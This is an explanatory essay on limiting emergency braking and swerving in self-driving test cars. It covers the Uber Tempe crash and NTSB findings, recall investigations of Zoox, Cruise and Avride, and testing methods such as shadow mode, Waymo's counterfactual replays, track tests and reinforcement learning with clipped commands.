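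Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded. Volvo used 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction, because the videos didn't show these exactly. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 variations, because it slowed enough for her to get past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

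Volvo ran the simulation on its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system was also designed to avoid or lessen collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, slightly below the test car's speed before it slowed for the turn. But independent tests gave broadly similar results. Thatcham Research, a British car safety testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with an XC90 of the same model year and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

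In the simulation, Volvo's system started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of the Volvo system's advantage therefore came from braking hard immediately, which Uber's limits ruled out. The NTSB found that Uber had switched off Volvo's system without fully replacing the protection it provided, and that Uber's own system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions.

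### The safety driver

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap of the test route, along the same stretch of road where the crash later happened.

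The safety driver told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet Uber had installed for communicating with the system. The tablet's records show that she didn't touch it during the last 19 minutes and that it displayed nothing requiring a response.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact. Herzberg was then about 74 metres ahead, entering the lane to the car's left. The NTSB calculated that the car would have stopped in time if full braking had started within 1.9 seconds of that moment. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding, depending on whether the driver saw her before the end of the bend.

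This estimate seems cautious. The NTSB allowed 2.1 seconds for the car to stop. A car braking that hard from 44 mph covers only about 21 metres, and the Volvo was still nearly 40 metres away two seconds before the impact. Even allowing for the time the brakes take to reach full force, an attentive driver would have had at least half a second more to react than the NTSB calculated. Drivers taken by surprise typically start braking within 1.0 to 1.5 seconds, so most should have been able to stop in time.

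Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than the car's video suggests. In the video, Herzberg appears out of the darkness only about two seconds before the impact. A police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer knew what to look for and was driving very slowly, so a driver at 45 mph would have had to be closer to see her, but 194 metres is more than twice the distance the driver needed to see her in time.

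The NTSB considered the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the software in control. This helps explain why her attention lapsed, but she deliberately broke Uber's rules by starting a television show.

### One driver instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat and the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording easier, and gave both jobs to the driver. This let the company put more test cars on the road.

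According to the NTSB, removing the observer gave the remaining driver more to do, including tasks that required looking away from the road. It also left no one else in the car who could have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to pay attention. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg argued that Uber itself had become complacent and had removed the observer partly because the tests were going so well.

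Uber had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely checked the recordings. From April 2017 to February 2018, the company caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of the Tempe driver before the crash.

The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes an organisation poorly equipped to notice such problems. Uber's self-driving division had a team for the technical safety of its system, but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan.

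Uber's braking limits made the car depend heavily on an attentive driver, because the software left the most urgent situations to the driver without warning. Uber also switched off Volvo's system, the only other automatic protection against hitting a pedestrian. It should therefore have supervised its drivers more closely, but it removed the second employee and rarely reviewed the recordings.

### The NTSB's probable cause

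The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing causes Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and lack of measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

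Two other factors it named were that Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and that Arizona's transportation department did too little to oversee automated vehicle testing.

The probable-cause statement doesn't mention the braking limits, which the NTSB treated in a separate finding about the risks of testing. This ranking is defensible because an attentive driver or a timely prediction of Herzberg's path could have prevented the crash, and Volvo's automatic braking probably could have too. The limits mattered once these other protections had failed. By the calculation above, looser limits would have made the impact much slower but might not have prevented it.

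### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test a week later, and by the time the preliminary report appeared in May, the company had permanently ended its Arizona tests, as Fortune reported. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

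By then Uber had changed its emergency braking. It first shortened action suppression to less than a second while testing the effect, then removed the suppression. It also allowed the software to brake hard to lessen an impact it couldn't prevent, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The NTSB reports no change to the 7 m/s² cap.

Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking now stayed on while Uber's system was driving. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency to prevent interference. It also worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both try to brake.

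After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to the driver's supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. Uber had planned some of the technical changes before the crash.

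Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression. This is encouraging, since false alarms were the reason for the delay, but it's weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary in Tempe. Under the old limits, a car could stop in about 16 metres from 25 mph, the speed on the Pittsburgh loop, compared with 39 metres from 43 mph, the speed in Tempe. Far fewer situations would therefore have counted as emergencies in Pittsburgh. Uber had also improved the software's perception, which may have reduced false alarms and hidden any increase caused by the looser limits.

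Uber also replayed the Tempe sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross the car's path and began to brake more than four seconds before the impact, which prevented the crash in the replay.

This result supports the changes to perception and path prediction, though Uber ran the test itself and its engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid. It provides no evidence about the new braking limits, because the software recognised Herzberg early enough for the car to stop without emergency braking. With four seconds left before impact, the car could have stopped by braking at less than 3 m/s², well within the old cap.

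### The recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations. The NTSB (2019) sent them to the four recipients on 11 December and asked for replies within 90 days.

The NTSB addressed two recommendations to NHTSA. The first was to require a safety self-assessment from every developer that tests automated vehicles on public roads. The second was to evaluate these assessments and determine whether each developer had appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of safety drivers. Developers could already submit assessments voluntarily, but only 16 had done so when the NTSB completed its report, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

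Two more recommendations were that Arizona require an application before testing and have a group of experts review it. Each application would have to explain how the developer planned to manage the risk of crashes and inattentive drivers. The fifth was that the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, encourage other states to do the same. The last was that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for identifying and controlling risks.

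NHTSA (2020) replied in March that mandatory reports were not appropriate at that time. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to improve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement and asked the NTSB to classify its reply as an acceptable response.

Arizona had not tightened its rules when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, so other developers could still test there as Uber had. Uber had started its safety management system and expected to complete it by 2024.

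None of the six recommendations limits how long software may delay emergency braking or requires it to brake when a crash is unavoidable. Even if every recipient had complied, a developer could still have used Uber's original design by convincing the reviewers that its safety drivers would compensate for it.

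## Should hard swerves and hard braking be limited in the same way?

A developer should normally limit swerving more strictly than braking, because a needless swerve usually does much more harm than needless braking. Stricter limits on either manoeuvre reduce needless reactions but make the car more likely to fail to act on a real hazard. Uber, for example, delayed emergency braking so that its cars wouldn't react to false positives, and in Tempe one of them then failed to brake in time for a pedestrian.

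### How sure the software has to be

Suppose a manoeuvre prevents harm *B* if the hazard is real and causes harm *C* if it isn't. If the hazard is real with probability *p*, acting prevents *pB* of harm on average and causes (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than it causes, which means

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

As an invented example, suppose hitting a pedestrian causes 100 units of harm and needless hard braking causes 1 unit on average, because it usually only annoys people. The software should then brake hard if the chance of a real pedestrian is above 1/101, or about 1%. If a needless swerve causes 50 units on average, the software should swerve only if the chance is above 50/150, or about 33%. At a 10% chance, the car should therefore brake hard but not swerve.

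*B* includes only harm that the manoeuvre itself prevents. If the safety driver would have prevented nine in ten of these collisions anyway, *B* falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold for braking rises to about 9%. A developer who trusts the driver can therefore justify stricter limits on the software. This reasoning failed in Tempe because the driver wasn't watching.

A fixed cap on force does not depend on *p*. A developer could let the permitted force rise with the software's certainty, but an early prototype may assign high certainty to something that isn't there.

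### Why a needless swerve is usually worse

If the software brakes for a pedestrian who doesn't exist, the car stays in its lane and the road ahead is clear, so the danger is being hit from behind. If the following driver eventually brakes just as hard, the gap shrinks by the speed the test car loses multiplied by that driver's reaction time. For example, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² for one second loses 7 m/s. If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 10.5 metres, which is about half a second's driving at 45 mph and less than the gap most drivers leave.

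The software can limit this harm by releasing the brakes as soon as the false hazard disappears. The driver might not override them, since most participants in the Ingolstadt simulator never pressed the accelerator to cancel needless braking.

A car that swerves at 3 m/s² leaves its lane at about the moment an average driver starts to correct it. If the software detects the error after one second, the car has already moved 1.5 metres sideways, is drifting at 3 m/s, and needs another 1.5 metres to stop the drift. By then it may have hit a vehicle in the next lane or left the road.

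Even slow sideways errors can leave a car in a dangerous place. The robotaxi developer Zoox recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars sometimes crossed lane lines needlessly near intersections and could stop in front of oncoming traffic. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), one cause was that the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles. No collisions had occurred.

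### Needless braking with someone close behind

Needless braking is much more dangerous when a motorcycle is close behind. Within four days in April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test cars that were driving themselves with a safety driver on board. According to Zoox, the car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcycle travelling between lanes of traffic came up quickly behind the other car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked.

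NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) points out that people behind a car can't reasonably anticipate or react to such hard braking. In both crashes, the software had braked for a road user whose front was level with or behind the front of the car. NHTSA asked Zoox to count every time its software had braked at more than 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²).

The investigation ended in March 2025. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the cars contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist, cyclist or pedestrian, and three caused injuries. Zoox had argued that the situations were too unlikely and the harm too small for either type of error to count as a defect, but it recalled the software. It reported no further cases of either type of error after April 2024.

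A larger investigation concerned Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. *Cruise Driverless Car Recall Closes Sudden Braking Investigation* reports that the investigation began after other vehicles rear-ended Cruise cars with human supervisors on board. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) lists 7,632 hard-braking events and ten crashes to which the cars contributed. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user.

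These figures give a rough estimate of *C*. If all the hard braking was needless, it led to a crash about once in 760 times. If only a tenth was needless but that tenth caused all ten crashes, the figure is about once in 76. If braking when needed prevents one crash of similar severity, the threshold for braking is between about 0.1% and 1.3%. NHTSA counted events by how hard the car braked, regardless of whether it had a good reason, so the published numbers can't narrow this range.

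An average like this understates the danger to people close behind. According to Cruise's recall notice, one cause of the unexpected braking was that the cars wrongly predicted where a closely following road user would go. This error can happen only when someone is close behind, which is when needless braking does the most harm. If *C* is 20 units instead of 1, the threshold for braking rises from 1% to 17%.

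It is better to require more certainty before the car brakes hard for someone beside or behind it than to put a general cap on braking. Hard braking can help when a cyclist alongside is about to cut in, but it seldom helps with a motorcycle approaching from behind.

### What a ban on swerving costs

A car braking at 7 m/s², Uber's cap, takes *v*²/14 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second. It could instead move 2 metres sideways to pass a narrow obstacle. With a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², it builds up sideways speed for half the manoeuvre and removes it during the other half. This takes 2√(2/3), or about 1.63 seconds, during which the car travels 1.63*v* metres. Braking therefore takes less distance than swerving at speeds below 22.9 metres per second, or about 51 mph, and more at higher speeds.

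The last column of the table covers the case where a hazard appears just far enough ahead for a swerve to avoid it, but the car is only allowed to brake.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve | Result if the car only brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 9 m | 18 m | stops in time |
| 45 mph | 29 m | 33 m | stops in time |
| 65 mph | 60 m | 47 m | hits the obstacle at about 30 mph |
| 75 mph | 80 m | 55 m | hits the obstacle at about 42 mph |

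The comparison assumes a stationary obstacle, a free lane beside the car and tyres that grip well. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) gives friction coefficients of 0.8 to 1 for dry asphalt, 0.7 to 0.8 for wet roads and 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow. Braking at 7 m/s² requires a coefficient of about 0.7, so it is barely possible on a wet road. On packed snow, the car might manage 2.5 m/s² in any direction, and swerving would need less distance than braking at speeds above about 20 mph. However, a swerve on snow is also much harder for the driver to correct.

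The crossover speed also depends on the developer's other limits. If braking and steering both build up at 5 m/s³, it barely changes, to 52 mph. If braking may build up at 20 m/s³, as Uber allowed after the crash, while steering keeps the lower limit, braking needs less distance than swerving up to about 68 mph. Letting the brakes act faster therefore removes much of the reason to swerve. A braking cap of 3.5 m/s² lowers the crossover to 26 mph. With that cap, the car needs 58 metres to stop from 45 mph, and if the developer also bans swerving, it can't steer around an obstacle closer than that.

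De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, engineers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, found a crossover of only 8 metres per second, or 18 mph, in *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*. They limited both braking and lateral acceleration to a comfortable 2 m/s². The simple formula happens to give the same crossover with those limits, although their model also moves the car a full lane of 3.7 metres and allows for its corners swinging out as it turns. They found that harder braking raises the crossover, but swerving still needs less distance at high enough speeds because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

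De Iaco and colleagues calculated that, at 20 metres per second, the safe following gap for a car able to swerve was 65% to 79% shorter than for a car that could only brake comfortably. A test car shouldn't use this advantage, because the calculation assumes a free lane or shoulder and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, which a computer can achieve but a safety driver can't.

Both comparisons also assume that the car either brakes or swerves. On a dry road it can do both at once, since braking at 7 m/s² while accelerating sideways at 3 m/s² requires a total of 7.6 m/s² from the tyres. From 45 mph, the combined manoeuvre clears the obstacle in about 24 metres, compared with 29 metres for stopping. A car that only brakes within those 24 metres hits the obstacle at about 19 mph. With these figures, the combination needs less distance than braking alone from about 26 mph, so a ban on swerving increases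 the distance needed to avoid an obstacle even at speeds well below 51 mph. But the software has to keep adjusting the steering as the car slows, which creates more chances for error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* describes an empty Zoox car that attempted something similar in June 2026. When it drove into a smoke-covered fire scene, it braked hard while trying to steer away and then stopped.

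### When the driver interrupts a correct manoeuvre

A correct swerve and a steering fault feel the same at first. The driver may not have seen the obstacle, and even if they have, they don't know what the software is about to do. In the simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, startled drivers often resisted correct swerves and hit the obstacle.

Interrupting a swerve halfway can be worse than not swerving at all. Halfway through the 2-metre swerve in the example, the car is moving sideways at 2.4 m/s. If pressing the brake pedal at that point also switches off the automated steering, as in openpilot, the wheels straighten but the car keeps heading towards the next lane. Even if it brakes at 7 m/s² from 45 mph, a second later it is about 3 metres from its original line. A developer could let the pedal add braking without cancelling the steering, but then pressing it would no longer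 stop a faulty swerve.

In *Human Factors of Driving Automation*, part of the US university research programme Safe-D, Britten and Hankey (2023) studied how often drivers interrupt evasive manoeuvres. They put 36 people aged 30 to 75 in the driver's seat of a Ford Edge that seemed to drive itself, but an experimenter steered it from the back seat with a second set of controls. The participants knew that this person could step in if necessary, which may have reassured them.

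After about two hours on public roads, the car followed another vehicle along a test track at 45 mph. The vehicle ahead then revealed a cardboard box in the lane. The car braked for half of the participants and swerved for the other half, both at about 0.3 g (3 m/s²). The participants didn't need to do anything, and the researchers had told them they didn't have to watch the road in this mode.

Of the 34 participants with usable video, 11 reached for the controls and only two intervened, one in each group. Both switched the system off with the brake pedal. One pressed it 3 seconds after the car began to brake, then steered around the box. The other pressed it 2.3 seconds after the car began to swerve, and didn't steer until the car had finished changing lanes. Neither caused a dangerous situation.

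Britten and Hankey conclude that about 0.3 g is appropriate for evasive manoeuvres because it doesn't lead drivers to intervene unsafely. Only two of the 34 drivers intervened, which is too few to show that. The true share of drivers who intervene could be as high as 20%, and nobody knows how many of them would do it safely.

Drivers may intervene more often when a manoeuvre is harder or starts later. *Do you trust me?* (2023), the journal article on the same experiment, reviews earlier simulator studies. When a car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in, 16% to 26% of drivers intervened, and some interventions led to collisions. That braking began when the vehicle ahead was less than a third of a second away, compared with about 1.5 seconds for the box. In another study, more than half of the drivers intervened when the car performed a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a safe state.

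A safety driver will probably interrupt more correct manoeuvres than the Safe-D participants did. Both participants who intervened on the track had been looking at the road just before the manoeuvre, as a safety driver always should be. A safety driver also expects errors and is told to act on them.

### Between a ban and full authority

If a developer lets the software brake hard but never swerve, the safety driver can treat any sudden turn of the wheel as a fault and correct it at once, without first looking for an obstacle. This is the best argument for banning swerves, and it is strongest in cities, where speeds are low and braking usually needs less distance than swerving.

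Recent crashes add to the case for limiting swerves. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which offers rides through Uber's app in Dallas. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists 16 crashes, all with an operator in the driver's seat. Videos show cars changing lanes into other vehicles. A ban on emergency swerves wouldn't have prevented those collisions, but software that misjudges the next lane when it has time to check is unlikely to do better in an emergency.

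Some of Avride's cars also hit stationary objects that stuck out into their lane. A developer can let the software avoid such objects by swerving within the lane. Moving 0.75 metres sideways, as UN Regulation 79 allows in some emergencies, takes one second at 3 m/s². Above about 31 mph, this needs less distance than stopping at 7 m/s². If the software swerves by mistake, a car that started in the middle of its lane will still be inside it.

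However, the driver loses the simple rule. For the first half second, a swerve of 0.75 metres is identical to one of 2 metres, so the driver can't yet tell whether the car will stay in its lane. Even that lane may not be empty, as in the case of the motorcycle in San Francisco.

An independent emergency brake, like the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, addresses the opposite error, in which the driving software fails to react to a real hazard. With such a brake, the developer can cap the driving software's own braking at a moderate level and leave full braking to the second system. Volvo's factory-fitted system might have braked in Tempe if Uber had left it on.

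Another Zoox recall, in 2025, illustrates the need. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, Zoox's software could be too confident about what a vehicle emerging from a driveway would do. Above 40 mph, the Zoox car might then be unable to avoid a collision. A brake that responds to measured distance and closing speed doesn't depend on that prediction, although it may still act too late to prevent a crash. Avride's cars also failed to slow down for stopped vehicles, and their operators didn't prevent the crashes. NHTSA's list leaves out the crashes that operators did prevent, so it doesn't show how often they failed. It does show that relying on the operator to brake in an emergency is not enough.

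A second system can also help the software decide whether to act. Suppose the main software puts the chance of a real hazard at 10%, and the second system detects 90% of real hazards but also reports 5% of false ones. If the second system also reports the hazard, the chance rises to 67%, well above the 33% threshold for swerving in the invented example. If it reports nothing, the chance falls to about 1.2%, which is barely enough to justify braking on an empty road and not enough with a motorcycle close behind. The calculation works only if the two systems make their mistakes independently. If both use cameras that would mistake the same shadow for a pedestrian, the second adds no evidence.

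## What can a developer not learn while the limits are on?

While authority limits are on, road tests can't show a developer how the system performs in an emergency. If the software requests braking at 9 m/s² and the limit is 4 m/s², the log contains the request and the result of braking at 4 m/s². It doesn't show whether the tyres would have gripped at 9 m/s², whether the cameras would have kept track of the pedestrian as the car's nose dipped, or whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. If the safety driver takes over, the log doesn't show how the weaker braking would have ended either.

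Ordinary driving stays below the limits, so the log covers it fully. The missing cases are mostly dangerous ones, so a crash-free record can mislead. If safety drivers deal with every emergency, a system that drives perfectly in normal traffic but would mishandle half of all emergencies will have the same crash record as one that could have handled them all.

### What the limits leave intact

The limits restrict the software's commands but don't affect the sensors, so the developer can still check whether the software detected what was there and whether other road users went where it predicted. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, and engineers could have found that error in the logs without the car ever braking hard. The limits also leave lane keeping, routine braking and normal turns unchanged.

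The developer can also count the emergency manoeuvres the software requested and review the recordings to see how many of the hazards were real. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles and the software requests 200 emergency manoeuvres, 20 of them for real hazards. The software then produces a false positive about every 560 miles, and a given request has a 10% chance of being justified. By the invented thresholds in the previous section, the software should be allowed to brake hard but not to swerve.

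This count is right only if the log contains what the software would have done without the limit. Uber's software planned within its limits, so in Tempe it planned only a gentle slowdown. A search of the log for hard-braking plans would have missed the emergency. To avoid this, a developer can run a second copy of the planning software that has no limits and no connection to the brakes or steering.

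Counting requests also says nothing about hazards the software never noticed. For those, the developer needs a comparison with what a human did.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode provides that comparison. While a human drives, the computer records what the software would have done, and engineers compare this with what the driver did. If the software planned to brake hard but the driver carried on without trouble, the hazard was probably a false positive. If the driver braked hard and the software planned nothing, the software probably missed a real hazard.

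In shadow mode the software can't move the car, so a developer can run it in ordinary customers' cars and collect far more miles than a test fleet could. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tesla was the first company to use shadow mode explicitly to select valuable data from mass-produced vehicles. The driver's decisions can also serve as training examples, as *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes.

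The drawback is that the software's plans never affect what the sensors pick up next, as its commands would in closed-loop testing. Engineers call this open-loop testing. Practitioners who contributed to *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) named the missing feedback as one reason open-loop tests make it hard to measure how much damage a perception error does.

Suppose the software would steer half a degree off course at 25 metres per second. In shadow mode, the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and the software makes a new plan from there every tenth of a second. Each plan is only about two centimetres out by the time the next one replaces it, which looks harmless. If the software were driving, the car could be a metre off course after five seconds. Shadow mode can't show whether the software would let the car drift that far, correct the drift, or overcorrect.

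It also can't show how the car or other people would respond to an emergency manoeuvre, because the manoeuvre never happens. And a careful human driver slows down early, so the software may never face the emergencies that its own driving would have led to.

### Replaying takeovers: Waymo's 2020 results

Counterfactual simulation provides some of the missing feedback. The best-known public example is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators. It also covers 65,000 miles driven in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020 with no one behind the wheel.

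For each takeover, Waymo started a simulation from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the operator intervened. It used the software version that had been running in the car, because later versions incorporated lessons from these same takeovers. The simulation then computed where the car would have gone without the takeover.

At first, the other road users in the simulation moved as recorded. If the simulated car never overlapped with any of them, Waymo counted no collision. If it did, Waymo replaced that person's recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions. The modelled person reacted after a delay, then braked or swerved within human limits. Waymo had fitted these models to recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, with different versions for lorry drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

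In simulation, more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most takeovers have nothing to do with safety. The table lists every contact, even trivial ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, typically at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
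| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In two of the 29 simulated cases, a real contact also occurred after the takeover, but it was less severe than the simulated one. The other 27 would not have appeared in a crash record.

Nearly all the angled collisions turned up only in simulation, because an operator can often prevent one by taking over. An operator can do little about being hit from behind, so a developer who looked only at the actual contacts would conclude that this was the main danger. The angled collisions were also among the worst. Of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle, five were simulated, and four of those five were angled.

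These results depend on assumptions about how other people would react. In the simulated head-on collision, a car was coming the wrong way down Waymo's lane late at night. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, so in the simulation the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. A driver who braked or swerved might have avoided the crash.

The models also gave only one response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary. At 45 mph, a driver who reacts half a second later travels another 10 metres before braking. Waymo acknowledges that some simulated collisions might not have happened on the road, and that some harmless replays might have ended in a crash if another driver had been distracted.

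A replay also becomes less reliable as the simulated car departs from the recorded one. If the operator kept a steady speed and the simulated car brakes at 7 m/s², the two are 14 metres apart after two seconds. The recorded camera and laser data then show the scene from the wrong place, so the developer has to correct or replace them.

A developer whose test cars have authority limits must also decide whether the simulated car should have them. If it does, the replay estimates what the test car would have done without its driver. Removing the limits gives an estimate of what the finished product would do, but that estimate relies on a model of hard braking or swerving that the road tests never checked.

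None of the 47 contacts was severe enough to make serious injuries likely. But even with no serious collisions in 6.1 million miles, the true rate could be as high as one every two million miles, at 95% confidence. Waymo warns that the mileage is too small to support conclusions about severe crashes.

Waymo's (2020) overview of its safety methods describes another kind of replay, in which new software drives through old recordings from beginning to end. Uber did this on a small scale when it replayed the Tempe crash with later software. Such replay is much faster than road driving, and Waymo simulates millions of miles a day. Road driving with simulated takeovers is more credible, because the software actually controls the car nearly all the time. Waymo considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient on its own.

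### Emergency manoeuvres on a closed track

On a closed track, a developer can switch the limits off and let the car carry out the whole manoeuvre. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo combined track tests with simulation before it offered driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

Waymo assembled more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. That road user was a pedestrian or cyclist in 48% of them and a vehicle in the rest. Waymo staged many on a track to record sensor data, then sometimes changed the other road user's speed or position in the recording to make the situation more urgent. It generated others entirely by computer, especially those at high speed.

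The software then drove through all of them in simulation. To pass, it had to have no more collisions and no more serious injuries than a model of a sober, attentive driver. The software met this standard, which Waymo applied separately to 35 groups of scenarios so that good results in one group couldn't offset bad results in another.

To check the simulation, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins. A specialist sat behind the wheel but let the software continue even if it was about to hit the mannequin. The simulation had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most scenarios, the simulated car also had to be at least as far forward as the real one, which shows that the simulation wasn't assuming better brakes than the car had.

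In these track tests, the real car completes an emergency manoeuvre, which it can't do in a limited road test. But Waymo could run the tests only with targets that are safe to hit, so it didn't use them to check the simulation in the 52% of scenarios that involved another vehicle.

The tests also leave out most of what makes hard braking risky. Waymo's collision count excludes impacts to the rear of its car, and the method doesn't estimate whether a swerve or sudden stop would cause a crash with someone who wasn't part of the original conflict. A staged test also can't show how often the software reacts to hazards that don't exist, because the testers include a hazard every time. A developer needs the count of requests from the road to learn that.

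A more recent example comes from the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) propose a "driver licensing test" of 14 scenarios, graded by how hard the car has to brake. For vehicles cutting in, they based the grades on 11,701 real examples. A high-risk case requires harder braking than 99% of the human drivers used.

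They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failure. In simulation, the open-source driving software Autoware passed six or eight of the 14 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). On the track, a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving passed both scenarios they tried, at several levels of risk. The team calls the track runs a demonstration rather than a full assessment.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Autoware would crash in normal traffic. Dangerous events are rare, so the researchers made them more common in the simulation and gave each resulting crash less weight. For example, if a dangerous cut-in happens 1,000 times as often in the simulation as on the road, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. They estimated one crash about every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. This method requires far less simulated driving,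 but its accuracy depends on the estimate of how often people really cut in like that.

### What 300 clean runs prove

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives approximately the same upper limit.

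| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the developer needs about 470 trials in total, with no second failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If a team runs 100 different cases three times each, and the three runs always turn out the same, it has in effect done 100 trials, and the upper limit is 3%. Repeats still help find failures that happen only some of the time.

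More importantly, the figure applies only to situations like those on the track. Suppose the tests represent 90% of real emergencies, and the system fails in 1% of those. If it fails in 30% of the others, perhaps because the road is wet or the pedestrian comes out from behind a van, its overall failure rate is 3.9%, which more runs on the same dry track won't reveal.

Road tests help find situations missing from a developer's scenario library, even when the safety driver takes over in every emergency. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed real takeovers, and 106 (25%) were of a type that Waymo's library didn't cover. In 46 of those, a vehicle was leaving a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way. Waymo added the missing types to the library.

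### Learning from clipped commands

Limits can also distort what software learns from its own driving. In reinforcement learning, software tries out commands, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually adjusts how it chooses commands. Suppose a checker caps braking at 3 m/s². Requests for 4 and 9 m/s² then have the same effect and earn the same reward, so the software can't learn which is better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

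How much the limits harm training depends partly on which braking command the developer stores. Suppose the software requests 9 m/s² and the limit reduces this to 3 m/s². If the training data pairs the original request with the slowdown that followed, the software learns that a request for 9 m/s² produces only gentle braking, and it may brake far too hard once the limit is removed. If the data contains the reduced command instead, the software avoids this error but still learns nothing about harder braking.

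A common remedy for action aliasing is to reduce the reward in proportion to how much the checker changed the command. Markgraf and colleagues cite experiments, including some with real quadcopters, in which this often worked better than a fixed penalty or none. The penalty makes sense for a permanent limit, but with a temporary one it could teach the software not to request hard braking even for a child in the road. The number of emergency requests would also fall, and the developer might mistake that for a drop in false positives.

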